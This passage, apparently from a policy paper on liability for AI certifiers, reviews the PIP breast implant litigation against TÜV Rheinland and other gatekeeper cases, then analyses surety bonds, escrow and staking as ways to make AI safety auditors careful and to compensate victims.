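EU law allowed PIP to sell its implants only with a CE mark, which a manufacturer puts on a product after an assessment against EU requirements. A notified body had to take part in the assessment. Notified bodies are certifiers, mostly private, that a government approves but the manufacturer chooses and pays. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. From 1997 to 2010, TÜV assessed PIP's quality system and examined its design documents. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished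 implants.

TÜV announced its visits in advance. According to the Bundesgerichtshof's judgment, PIP switched production to the approved silicone before each visit and hid all traces of the industrial silicone it was really using. French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010. Estimates of the number of women affected range from 400,000 (Implant Register, *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros*, 2024) to more than 500,000 (DW, *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants*).

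After PIP became insolvent, TÜV was the only defendant with money for most victims. PIP's insurer, Allianz, tried to void the policy because PIP had lied to it. A French appeal court held Allianz to the policy but limited the cover to €3 million, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. That is €7.50 for each of 400,000 women. The EU's Court of Justice later let Allianz exclude harm outside French territory, as Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*.

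Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German judges asked the EU court what a notified body had to do. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court also found that their role was to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when patients could claim.

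#### What the German and French courts decided

Schmitt lost in Germany four months later, as DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reported. The lower court had found that TÜV breached no duty, and the Bundesgerichtshof was bound by that finding.

The 2020 case went differently. A health insurer sued to recover the €50,287.15 it had spent on removal operations for 26 women. The lower courts had dismissed the claim without deciding whether TÜV had been careless, so the Bundesgerichtshof had to assume it had been and rule on whether patients could have a claim at all.

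The judges rejected the argument that TÜV's contract with PIP also protected the patients. PIP had bought the assessment to get its products onto the market, and the women couldn't have relied on TÜV's work because it was invisible to them. But the judges accepted that TÜV could be liable in tort. They read the law on medical devices as protecting individual patients and as giving the notified body part of that task. Since the state could be liable if a public authority did such checks badly, they saw no good reason to exempt a private firm in the same role. They said PIP's insolvency alone would not have justified making somebody else pay. They sent the case back to Nuremberg for findings on what TÜV had done.

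In France, the commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, and the Cour de cassation, the country's highest civil court, annulled the reversal in 2018. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown that it was buying far too little approved silicone for the implants it sold.

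The Aix court did ask in February 2021, in a group of later claims, and found that the mismatch was obvious over several years. It reasoned that anyone who noticed it would have had to investigate further, particularly by surprise visits, and that these would have exposed the hidden gel (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable that May, though it rejected many of the claims. TÜV's lawyer replied that the Versailles appeal court had ruled the other way in January (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Implants mammaires, le certificateur TUV reconnu coupable par la cour d'appel*, 2021).

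The Cour de cassation took up four of these cases in May 2023. *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) records that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 and didn't hide this in the accounts that the auditors could see. The auditors had also noted serious and recurring problems with sterilisation and the handling of complaints. They played these down, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew steadily closer to the company. The French judges held that these were warning signs of the kind described in *Schmitt* and that they justified an unannounced visit.

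The French judges also said that the CE mark gives users confidence, including users outside the EU, whereas the German judges had said that it was no special seal of quality and that patients had placed no particular trust in it. Each court still found a route by which a careless notified body could owe patients money. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a working paper on firms that check AI systems, describes the result after *Schmitt* as exoneration in Germany and liability in France for the same conduct. The 2020 judgment, which the paper also mentions, has narrowed that gap.

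Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the 2023 rulings confirmed TÜV's responsibility for good. TÜV called them "another step", since the court had quashed all or part of the appeal judgments and sent the case to Lyon. The newspaper seems right about fault, but TÜV has a point about how much it owes. In *Pourvoi n° T 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation held that the appeal judges had contradicted themselves by blaming TÜV for CE marks from April 2001 onwards after finding that the fraud started in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. A woman who received her implants in 2003 could lose her claim because of those dates.

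TÜV also stresses that French criminal courts convicted PIP and its managers of defrauding it. They did, but a certifier can be defrauded and still have been careless in missing the fraud.

#### What TÜV had to pay

The first Toulon judgment awarded nearly 1,700 women a provisional €3,000 each while experts assessed their losses. TÜV had paid €5.8 million by the time it won on appeal in 2015, DW reported, and in principle the recipients then had to return the money.

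The later figures are for awards, which may differ from what TÜV has paid. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that in 2017 the Toulon court awarded another €3,000 each to 20,000 women, or €60 million in all. On appeal, the Aix court accepted 13,456 claimants, whose awards come to about €40 million. It rejected 6,205 others because their papers didn't prove that they had the model TÜV certified.

Full compensation came much later. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) describes awards to 13 women of between €7,000 and just over €37,000, averaging €16,555. Implant Register reported that a court ordered TÜV in January 2024 to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, again about €16,500 per recipient. If 400,000 women received that much, the total would be roughly €6.6 billion, almost certainly more than TÜV could pay.

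Liability got victims money, even from a certifier that had itself been deceived. But the first individual awards came almost 13 years after inspectors discovered the fraud, and many women got nothing because they couldn't prove which implant they had. Victims of an AI system could find it even harder to prove their case. They may have to show which version of a model, with which tools and filters, was running on the day of the harm, and the developer would hold most of the records.

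The evidence against TÜV also has a close equivalent in AI. The courts compared the amount of gel PIP bought with the implants it made. An auditor can similarly compare the computing power a developer used with the training runs it declared, and Brundage and colleagues recommend this check at AAL-2 and above. If an auditor ignored a mismatch, a court that followed the French judges would probably find the auditor careless, even if the developer had lied skilfully.

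Langenbucher notes that the EU changed its rules after the scandal to require notified bodies to make unannounced visits. A certifier will find it harder to defend failing to make a check that its standard already requires.

### Ship inspectors and rating agencies

Classification societies inspect ships and certify that they are fit to sail. In February 1986 the *Nicholas H* developed cracks in its hull while carrying a cargo across the Atlantic. A surveyor for the Japanese society NKK first called for permanent repairs, then accepted temporary ones after the owner objected. The ship sank about a week later. The law limited the shipowner's liability, so the cargo owners recovered $500,000 from the shipowner and sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million.

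The House of Lords rejected the cargo owners' claim in 1995, although it assumed that the surveyor had been careless and the loss was physical. The majority thought that a duty of care would upset the international rules dividing losses between shipowners and cargo owners, who insure against them. They also worried that classification societies facing lawsuits would become defensive, and that the claims would divert them from protecting lives and ships at sea. The court accepted more or less the same argument that is made for shielding AI certifiers. But shipping already had a settled system of liability limits and insurance to protect, which AI does not yet have.

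French courts were much harder on RINA, the Italian classification society that had renewed the tanker *Erika*'s certificate despite signs of corrosion. The *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. In 2012 the Cour de cassation upheld RINA's criminal conviction and its liability, jointly with the oil company Total and others, for about €200 million of damages. Because the liability was joint, the victims could collect from Total whatever RINA couldn't pay.

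Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, the classification society for the tanker *Prestige*, in New York for about $1 billion after the ship sank off Galicia in 2002. A federal appeals court ruled against Spain in 2012 because it had not produced enough evidence that the society had been reckless. The judges did not decide whether a classification society owes a coastal state any duty.

Credit rating agencies in the United States defended themselves for years by arguing that their ratings are opinions protected by the constitution as free speech. This defense often worked for ratings published to the general public. In 2015 Standard & Poor's agreed to pay federal and state governments $1.375 billion over its ratings of mortgage securities, but this money was not damages that investors had won in court. In the EU, according to Langenbucher, agencies can owe damages for intentional or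 grossly negligent misconduct.

An Australian case is a better answer to Cardozo than the American ones. Standard & Poor's gave its top rating to complex notes, and a group of local councils that bought them lost most of what they invested. The Federal Court of Australia held the agency liable in *Bathurst Regional Council v. Local Government Financial Services* (2012), and the ruling survived appeal. The agency couldn't know who would buy the notes, but the size of the issue limited the total that buyers could lose. AI certificates rarely have such a limit, though a certifier could create one by certifying only a fixed number of deployments.

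### How much a gatekeeper should owe

Legal scholars have debated since the 1980s what gatekeepers should owe when their clients do wrong. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) argues that holding them liable makes sense only if penalties on the wrongdoer are too weak and the market gives gatekeepers too little reason to be strict. Gatekeepers must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably and detect it at a reasonable cost.

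Frontier AI meets the first condition whenever the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns, and arguably the second, since the developer pays the certifier. The third is doubtful while certification is voluntary, because a developer can release its model without a certificate or look for a more lenient certifier. The fourth depends on the depth of the audit. An AAL-1 auditor can't detect lies from a developer determined to deceive it, however much it spends, so making it liable for missing them would not help it catch more.

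Frank Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), proposed strict liability. A gatekeeper, such as an auditor, would owe an agreed percentage of whatever its client owed for securities fraud, above a minimum set by law. It couldn't defend itself by proving that it had been careful, so courts would no longer have to decide whether an audit had been reasonable. John Coffee accepted strict liability in *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform* (2004) but wanted to cap it at a multiple, such as ten times, of the highest annual fee the client had recently paid. He feared that without a cap one lawsuit could destroy a firm, when few large auditors remained.

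Assaf Hamdani's main objection in *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) was that gatekeepers often can't tell honest clients from dishonest ones. They then have to charge every client for the average risk, so honest clients subsidise dishonest ones and may leave the market. Suppose that one developer in ten is deceptive, and that the yearly chance of a disaster is 5% for a deceptive developer and 0.1% for an honest one. A strictly liable certifier with $30 million to lose would expect to pay $177,000 a year per client. If it charged every client that amount, an honest developer would pay about six times the $30,000 that its own risk justifies.

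That distortion adds only 9% to a $2 million fee. If the certifier had to be able to pay the whole $600 million, the average would rise to $3.5 million, more than the fee. So Hamdani's objection is fairly weak when the certifier has too little money to help the victims much, and becomes serious at about the point where the certifier could pay them in full. When certification is compulsory, honest developers can't respond by going without a certificate, though some might stay out of the business altogether.

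The next table applies these rules to the invented example, assuming that victims have a valid claim and that the certifier's highest recent annual fee was $2 million. For Partnoy's rule, it also assumes an agreed share of 5% of the developer's $600 million liability.

| Rule | Certifier pays if careless | Certifier pays after an honest error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No duty to the victims, as in *Ultramares* | Nothing | Nothing |
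| Ordinary negligence | $30 million | Nothing |
| Partnoy's percentage | $30 million | $30 million |
| Coffee's cap at ten times the fee | $20 million | $20 million |

Strict liability makes the biggest difference after an honest error, when the certifier could have protected itself only by refusing the client or charging more.

Few legislatures have gone as far as Partnoy or Coffee, and several limit auditors' liability instead. Germany has long capped what a careless auditor owes the company it audits. After the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company whose accounts were fraudulent, Germany raised the cap for audits of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. Langenbucher points out that the reform still gave investors no right of their own to sue. Belgium's cap for listed companies is €12 million. In the United Kingdom, a company may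 agree a limit with its auditor if shareholders approve, but a court can raise a limit that isn't fair and reasonable. The United States has no general cap, though under a 1995 law an auditor that didn't knowingly break securities law usually owes only its own share of investors' losses.

### Courts and AI certifiers

Langenbucher argues against applying strict liability to AI certifiers. The concepts certifiers work with, such as fairness and explainability, don't have settled meanings, so it is hard to predict who would win a lawsuit and expensive to insure against losing one. Certifiers would protect themselves by recommending more compliance work than is useful. Although the public will read a narrow certificate as approval of the whole product, a certifier with limited access is often not the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. She would instead regulate who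 may certify, require certifiers to publish their methods, and set up a body similar to an audit committee inside the client company to work with them.

The point about access is strong, especially for AAL-1 audits. The point about vague standards is weaker, because vague standards are also a problem for negligence, where a court has to decide what a careful certifier would have done. Strict liability avoids that question, though the court must still decide whether the certificate was wrong. Her arguments do little to rule out ordinary negligence claims in a case like PIP, where the auditors had the figures. She also observes that new firms have little reputation to lose and may find it rational to please their clients. If so, they need some other reason to be careful, and liability could be one.

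Article 31(9) of the EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to take out "appropriate" liability insurance for their assessments, unless the member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. The Act sets no minimum amount. Langenbucher thinks the insurance is more likely meant to cover what the notified body owes the developer than what it owes third parties, because the Act gives injured people no right to damages.

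A liability policy normally pays what the policyholder legally owes, subject to its terms, so it may not matter much whom the drafters had in mind. If a German court read the AI Act as it read the law on medical devices, the notified body would owe injured people damages in tort, and an ordinary policy could cover those damages. But the court might read the Act differently, or the policy could exclude such claims.

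The insurance duty covers few certificates for now, because most developers of high-risk systems may assess themselves. According to Langenbucher, the main exception is certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when harmonised standards don't exist or the developer hasn't fully applied them. The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems that would bring them clients. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models, don't require a notified body.

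Developers are easier to hold liable in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but it does not apply to certifiers. Langenbucher notes that a developer that pays damages under the directive may be able to recover some of the money from a careless certifier, but their contract will often prevent this.

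Certifiers usually limit their liability by contract. The standard conditions of SGS, one of the world's largest testing and certification companies, have long set the limit at ten times the fee or $20,000, whichever is less. For a $2 million AI audit, that would be 1% of the fee. Such a clause binds the client that signed it, but usually not an injured third party. Certifiers therefore also make the client promise to reimburse them for third parties' claims, but this promise becomes almost worthless if a disaster bankrupts the client.

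In the invented example, victims who won in court against the certifier would probably receive less than the $30 million it has in its own money and insurance. Many professional policies count the insurer's legal costs against the limit, so a $6 million defence would leave $14 million of the $20 million policy. The certifier's own $10 million would bring the total to $24 million. If the victims' lawyers took a third, the victims would receive $16 million, less than 3% of the harm.

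## The case for requiring certifiers to post a bond

Supporters of a bond want money for victims set aside by the day a certifier issues its first certificate, before anyone gets hurt. Victims who sue can wait years, as the PIP victims did, and can collect only what the certifier still has. A bond could pay them even if the certifier had gone bankrupt and, depending on its terms, might pay without a long lawsuit.

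Supporters also expect a bond to make certifiers more careful. A firm with few assets has little reason to fear a judgment it couldn't pay, but it would not want to lose money it had already handed over. Resilience, a website about energy and the environment, published the same argument about oil drilling, saying that a bond makes companies see the risk "in financial terms before the fact" rather than as a liability that nobody may ever enforce. The public could also use bonds to judge which certifiers trust their own work, because a certifier that expects its certificates to be right expects to get its money back.

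However, a bond large enough to deter a certifier from carelessness can be far too small to compensate the people harmed by its mistakes, and a small certifier may be unable to get a bond of either size.

### How a surety bond works

Some certifiers already post bonds. A notary certifies that the person signing a document is who they claim to be, and California requires every notary to have a $15,000 surety bond. If a notary carelessly accepts a forged signature on a deed, the homeowner who has to go to court to recover the house can claim on the bond. The surety company pays up to $15,000 and then bills the notary.

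A bond for an AI certifier could work in the same way:

1. A law requires the certifier (the principal) to have a bond before it issues certificates. It names the obligee, who could be a regulator or a trustee acting for victims, and defines the duty that the bond guarantees.
2. The certifier applies to a surety, which examines its accounts, its record and often its owners' wealth. The certifier signs an agreement to repay anything the surety pays out. The surety may also ask for collateral or for personal guarantees from the owners.
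3. The certifier pays the surety a fee, which it doesn't get back. Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, put the usual fee at 1% to 5% of the bond.
4. When the trigger occurs, the obligee or a victim sends the surety a claim. The surety investigates and can normally raise the defences that the certifier would have had.
5. If the claim is good, the surety pays, up to the amount of the bond.
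6. The surety recovers the payment and its legal costs from the certifier, starting with any collateral.

A surety bond is closer to credit than to insurance because the principal must repay the surety for any claims it pays. An insurer expects to pay claims and collects enough in premiums to cover them. A surety, like a bank, tries to accept only principals who will either meet their obligations or repay it, and its fee is mainly a charge for backing them with its own credit.

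Bonds have an advantage over insurance when somebody has lied, because an insurer may refuse to pay, as PIP's insurer tried to do. A surety usually has to pay an innocent obligee even if the principal lied to get the bond, and a bond can cover fraud by the principal. If a certifier took a bribe to pass a dangerous system, its bond could therefore pay out even if its insurer rightly refused.

The certifier's agreement to repay the surety deters careless work only up to the value of what the certifier owns. Suppose a certifier with $10 million in assets manages to get a $50 million surety bond. If the surety pays out the full amount, the certifier loses its $10 million and the surety loses the other $40 million. The victims recover more than they would have without the bond, but the certifier still risks only its $10 million. Any further deterrence has to come from the surety, which might inspect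 the certifier's work, charge a higher premium if the work is sloppy, or refuse to issue the bond.

### Cash, letters of credit and staked assets

A certifier could instead pay cash into escrow, an account that a neutral party controls. The certifier would then bear the whole loss, and payment wouldn't depend on a surety. Costanza and Cornwell argue that this costs little, because the business loses only the difference between the interest on the account and what it could have earned elsewhere. That may be about right for a mature company, but investors in a young testing firm expect a much higher return. If they want 12% a year and the account pays 4%, a $10 million deposit costs $800,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $500,000 for a surety bond of that size. The deposit would also leave the certifier in the invented example with no money to run the business.

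US federal construction law offers a compromise. The Miller Act of 1935 requires contractors on larger federal projects to provide a performance bond, but they may deposit US government securities instead of buying a bond from a surety. The contractor signs a document letting the government collect on the securities if the contractor defaults. If the contractor does the work, the government returns them.

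A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when the beneficiary presents certain documents. For an AI certificate, the document might be a regulator's signed statement that the certificate was wrong. The bank checks that the document is in order and pays without asking whether the regulator was right. This is probably the fastest way to get money to victims. The certifier then has to repay the bank, and it bears the cost of a mistaken demand while it disputes the demand with the regulator. Banks will usually want collateral from a small firm.

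Staking comes from blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. On some of them, the people who check transactions lock up digital tokens, and the software takes some away if they break the rules. This works well when software can detect the violation, such as someone signing two contradictory records. No software can reliably detect that a safety certificate was wrong, so a person or panel would have to decide, and staking would lose most of its speed. Tokens can also fall sharply in value. If a certifier staked its own tokens or shares, a scandal over a wrong certificate would probably wipe out much of their value just when they were needed to pay for the harm.

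### Paying victims or the state

A certifier that forfeits its bond loses the same amount whether the money goes to victims or to the treasury. Forfeiture to the state can therefore deter just as well as paying victims, and it may be easier to carry out. A regulator could declare the bond forfeit as soon as it found that the certificate was wrong, before anyone was hurt, and would not have to work out who lost what.

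A bond forfeited to the state does not compensate victims, so they and their lawyers have less reason to search for evidence that the certificate was wrong. Finding mistakes then depends on how hard the regulator looks, and a regulator short of funds might be tempted to find fault with good certificates. A law could let the regulator declare the forfeit but have an independent trustee distribute the proceeds to victims, so that the regulator would not profit from its own decision.

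### Why a certifier with few assets may be careless

The standard account of the judgment-proof problem is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Injurers who can't pay for all the harm they might do take too little care, and may also take up risky activities they would otherwise avoid.

In Shavell's model, an injurer who spends x on care has an accident with probability h(x), which falls as x rises. If the accident causes a loss L, the best level of care for society minimises x + h(x)L. Under strict liability, an injurer who has assets y, smaller than L, and who cares only about average gains and losses minimises x + h(x)y instead. The smaller y is, the less the injurer gains from spending on care, and an injurer with very few assets spends nothing.

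In the invented example, suppose careful work costs the certifier an extra $500,000 and cuts the chance of the $600 million disaster by two percentage points. The work prevents $12 million of expected harm, 24 times its cost. But the certifier has only $10 million to lose, so even if victims were sure to win every claim, careful work would reduce its expected liability by only $200,000. A certifier with no licence or reputation to protect would therefore do better to skip the work.

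One remedy Shavell considers is to require a minimum level of assets, which is roughly what a cash bond does. He objects that this shuts out firms that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for their worst possible accident. His example is a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A rule demanding $2 million in assets would exclude owners who would willingly pay the $100,000. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), he again warns that asset requirements may keep out firms with few assets, although they can also lead firms to take more care. A surety bond reduces this problem because a small firm can still enter the market if a surety is willing to back it.

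Another remedy is compulsory insurance. In the 1986 model, this works well if insurers can observe how careful the policyholder is and adjust the premium. If they can't, a fully insured injurer takes no care, because it pays the same premium whatever it does. A surety bond doesn't have quite this problem, because losses still come out of the principal's own assets first.

The law can also make richer parties pay for harm caused by those they control. This matters here because a large accounting firm could put its AI certification work into a small subsidiary with few assets. Requiring the subsidiary to post a bond or get a guarantee from its parent would put the parent's money back at risk.

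*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) describes how a bond could deter officials from taking bribes. A government can pay officials more than they would earn elsewhere, so that they fear losing their jobs, and recover the extra pay by charging an entrance fee when they start. The fee works as a bond because an official who is caught loses the job and the extra pay that the fee bought.

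In the simplest calculation, if a developer offers a certifier $3 million of consulting work in return for a favorable certificate, and the certifier has a 10% chance of getting caught, the certifier must stand to lose at least $30 million to be deterred. A government could create part of that loss without a bond by licensing few certifiers and letting them charge high fees, but developers would then pay for the deterrent.

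A good reputation can deter cheating, as a bond does. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that customers pay a reliable firm more than its costs, and that the firm stays honest as long as those future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. A reputation worth $50 million to a certifier that discounts the future at 10% a year must bring in $5 million of profit every year. With ten clients each paying $2 million a year, that is a 25% margin. An established firm might manage this, but a new one has almost no reputation to lose. Bonds therefore add the most deterrence for certifiers with weak reputations, though these firms also have the least money to post.

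### How large the bond has to be

The smallest bond that deters carelessness depends on three quantities. Let c be the extra cost of careful work, d the amount by which carelessness raises the chance of a harmful wrong certificate, and p the chance that a claim on the bond then succeeds. A careless certifier saves c, but its chance of losing the bond B rises by p × d. On average, carelessness therefore costs it pdB. Careful work is at least as profitable if pdB is at least c, so:

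B ≥ c / (pd)

If c is $500,000, d is 0.02 and p is 0.5, the bond must be at least $50 million. The formula doesn't include the size of the harm, so the same $50 million would deter a certifier whether its mistake could cost the victims $600 million or $6 billion.

The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well:

| Change from the basic case | Smallest deterrent bond |
| --- | --- |
| None | $50 million |
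| Every claim succeeds | $25 million |
| Only one claim in ten succeeds | $250 million |
| Carelessness adds half a percentage point of risk instead of two | $200 million |
| Careful work costs $100,000 more instead of $500,000 | $10 million |

A certifier that owns $10 million could afford only the last of these, and only by posting everything it has. A bond works best at getting firms to take cheap precautions they would otherwise skip out of laziness. It works badly when a precaution is expensive and only slightly reduces the risk, though such a precaution may not be worth much.

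Raising p, the chance that a wrong certificate is discovered, is often better than raising B, the size of the bond. *AME* (2026), a study of markets for generative AI, simulates how large a stake has to be when inspectors check only some of the work. With a 10% chance of an audit, a stake of a certain size was sufficient in at least 96% of simulated cases. With a chance below 5%, a stake more than twice as large was still sufficient in fewer than 99% of cases. The simulation doesn't cover safety certifiers, so its percentages don't apply to them, but they too would need a bond too large for anyone to post unless someone discovered wrong certificates fairly often.

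The formula assumes that the certifier has nothing else at stake. If the certifier would also lose $20 million in future profits when it forfeits the bond, a $30 million bond would be enough. The formula also assumes that the certifier forfeits the bond whether its error was honest or careless. Suppose a careful audit leaves a 1% chance of a harmful wrong certificate and a careless audit leaves a 3% chance. With the $50 million bond, even a careful certifier would lose an average of $250,000 per certificate, an eighth of its fee.

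If the bond paid only for carelessness, a careful certifier would expect to lose nothing, while a careless one would face the full 3% risk. The smallest bond that deters carelessness would then fall to about $33 million. Shavell found the same effect in negligence law, which gives injurers a stronger reason to take care because doing so frees them from all liability. But victims would have to prove carelessness. If that halved their chance of success, the bond would have to be about $67 million, which is more than a bond that also pays for honest errors.

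#### Why a surety might refuse

A certifier that owns $10 million can't post $50 million in cash, so it would need a surety. Even if the surety took all $10 million as collateral, it would have $40 million of its own at risk, and it would know that the certifier had only $10 million to lose. Careful work would cost the certifier $500,000 and save it $100,000 on average, so the certifier would be $400,000 better off careless. Carelessness would also raise the surety's expected loss by $400,000.

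A surety could in principle charge 1% to 5% of $50 million for this, or $500,000 to $2.5 million a year. But the certifier earns only $2 million from the audit, and has to pay its staff from that. Sureties also dislike bets that usually earn them a modest fee and occasionally cost them $40 million, especially when they have no record of past claims for that kind of work.

A certifier that needs a bond for more than it owns may well find no surety at a price it can afford, unless a richer owner guarantees repayment. Construction sureties write bonds for more than a contractor owns, but a contractor that defaults has often finished part of the building, so completing it may cost the surety much less than the full bond. A disaster involving a certified AI system would probably use up the whole bond at once.

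#### What the bond would leave unpaid

If the certifier did get the bond and it paid victims, those in the invented example would receive $150 million from the developer and $50 million from the bond. The other $400 million would remain unpaid before anyone sued the certifier.

A successful lawsuit wouldn't add the certifier's full $30 million to the bond payout, because the surety would seek the certifier's $10 million in assets as repayment. If the victims could still collect all $20 million of the certifier's professional insurance, their shortfall would be $380 million, compared with $420 million without the bond. The $50 million bond would therefore leave them $40 million better off, since the other $10 million replaces money they could have won from the certifier.

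The bond would have to be $450 million to close the whole gap left by the developer. At the usual rates, it would cost $4.5 million to $22.5 million a year, or two to eleven times the certifier's fee. A company with $5 billion of revenue, the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would apply, could pay that with less than half a percent of its revenue. It therefore makes sense to require a bond large enough to deter the certifier, and to get most of the compensation from the developer.

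### What a bond tells the public

A bond can show which certifiers are careful only if posting it costs them less than it costs careless ones. With the numbers above, a careless certifier expects to lose $500,000 more on a $50 million bond than a careful one. A careful certifier could therefore offer a bond that a careless one wouldn't want to match.

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) examines how far clients can believe a professional's promise to pay for mistakes. Its model covers professionals who use AI in their work, such as radiologists and auditors, rather than AI safety certifiers. Clients can no longer judge these professionals by the quality of their reports, since an AI can write a fluent one. Good professionals differ from others in their ability to catch the AI's mistakes. They can demonstrate this skill by pledging to pay for mistakes that get through, because they expect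 to pay less often than less skilled professionals would.

A certifier's pledge is credible only up to the amount the client can collect. If a certifier with capital W keeps a share r of the pledge and passes the rest to an underwriter with capacity K, the largest credible pledge is the smaller of W/r and K/(1 − r). This limit is highest when r = W/(W + K), where it equals W + K. For example, a certifier with $10 million and an underwriter willing to risk $40 million could credibly pledge $50 million if the certifier kept a fifth of the risk.

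Bauer's more surprising result is that a given pledge separates skilled providers from unskilled ones only for a certain range of jobs. The job has to be valuable enough for a skilled provider to make the pledge, but not so valuable that an unskilled one makes it too. The maximum width of that range is proportional to W + (1 + λ)qK, where λ is the underwriter's markup over expected losses and q, between 0 and 1, measures how accurately the underwriter checks the provider's skill.

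If the underwriter never checks, q is zero, and its capital can move the range towards more valuable jobs but can't widen it, however much capital there is. In the certifier's case, the range would be $10 million wide with an underwriter that doesn't check. With a 25% markup, it would be $35 million wide if the check identified the certifier's quality half the time and $60 million wide if it always did. The last figure can exceed $50 million because an unskilled provider also pays the markup on its higher expected losses.

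Bauer assumes an insurer that bears its share of the loss permanently, whereas a surety can demand repayment from the certifier. This difference is limited, because a surety can recover only what the certifier has. It bears the $40 million above that amount much as an insurer would.

In the model, an underwriter acting alone also chooses not to check, even though checking would leave it and the provider better off in total. If it charges skilled and unskilled providers the same rate, it profits by overcharging the skilled ones, and checking would end that profit. A law that required only a bond might therefore lead sureties to examine a certifier's balance sheet but not its audits. To get better audits, the law could require sureties to review a sample of them, or at least to publish what they review.

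But in the model, publishing what the underwriter found makes the pledge less useful to clients as evidence. That would matter little for AI certificates, since the public would still learn which certifiers were good, and the money would still be there for victims.

Making the bond compulsory, as its supporters want, creates a bigger difficulty. If every certifier has to post the same $50 million, posting it shows only that the certifier met the legal minimum. The public could still learn something from which certifiers failed to get a bond, which posted more than the minimum, and what rates sureties charged, if the law made those rates public. Voluntary bonds might not work either. Bauer shows that even where skilled providers could profitably set themselves apart with a pledge, there can also be a stable outcome in which nobody offers one.

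Sureties would also need time to learn which certifiers are careful. Suppose a careless certifier has ten clients a year, and each certificate it issues is two percentage points more likely to be wrong and cause harm than a careful certifier's. It would average one extra harmful error every five years. Claims records would therefore hardly differ between certifiers, and until many more certificates had been issued, a surety would have to judge certifiers by reading their work.

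### Bonds for risks nobody can estimate

The formula above requires a value for d, which for frontier AI is mostly a guess. In 1990, the environmental economists Costanza and Perrings proposed a different way to set a bond when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* suggested that companies whose activities might damage the environment should post a bond in advance.

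In Costanza and Cornwell's proposal, the company deposits an amount equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage it could do, and the money earns interest in escrow. The company gets part of the money back if it shows that the worst case didn't happen or would be less severe than feared. If damage occurs, the bond pays to repair it and possibly to compensate injured people. A court-like body settles refund disputes, and the company bears the burden of proof.

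A bond set at the worst-case amount of harm gives the company a reason to find out how dangerous its activity is. Without a bond, the company may prefer not to know, since uncertainty makes it harder for victims to prove anything. With one, its money stays tied up while the danger remains unknown. Kysar makes a similar argument in *Ecologic* for nanotechnology, whose benefits and risks were both very uncertain when he wrote. Critics most often object to the worst-case amount, but Kysar regards it as the main strength of the idea, because regulators often can't identify the ideal incentive even in principle. A bond lets the activity go ahead before anyone has settled how dangerous it is.

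The argument applies well to AI developers but less well to certifiers. A developer controls its system, earns the profits and can pay for research that would reduce the bond. A certifier that earns $2 million can't post a worst-case bond of $600 million or more, and it has little control over how the developer uses the system after the audit.

The two kinds of bond could work together. The developer would post a large bond and get part of it back as deeper audits showed that the worst case was less likely. But each favorable certificate would then be worth a lot of money to the developer, which would increase the pressure on the certifier to approve. The certifier would therefore have to post a larger bond too.

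Costanza and Cornwell accept that bonds favour large companies and call this "exactly the desired effect", because a business that can't cover its potential damage shouldn't pass the cost on to the public. They suggest that small companies could form associations to carry the risk, or switch to safer activities. A small certifier could join an association, but it couldn't switch to a safer activity and still be useful to people worried about frontier AI. Excluding a small certifier might also remove one of the few firms able to find a developer's mistakes.

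They also warn that some mining bonds were so low that companies found it cheaper to default than to restore the land. Even so, Boyd (2002) concluded in *Financial responsibility for environmental obligations* that American rules requiring companies to show they can pay for environmental damage had, on the whole, significantly improved deterrence and cost recovery.

#### Limits known from employment

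The best-known critique of the environmental proposal is *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991), a working paper that led to a journal article in 1993. It draws on research about whether employers could ask workers to post a bond against shirking, and identifies moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions as three limits on bonds.

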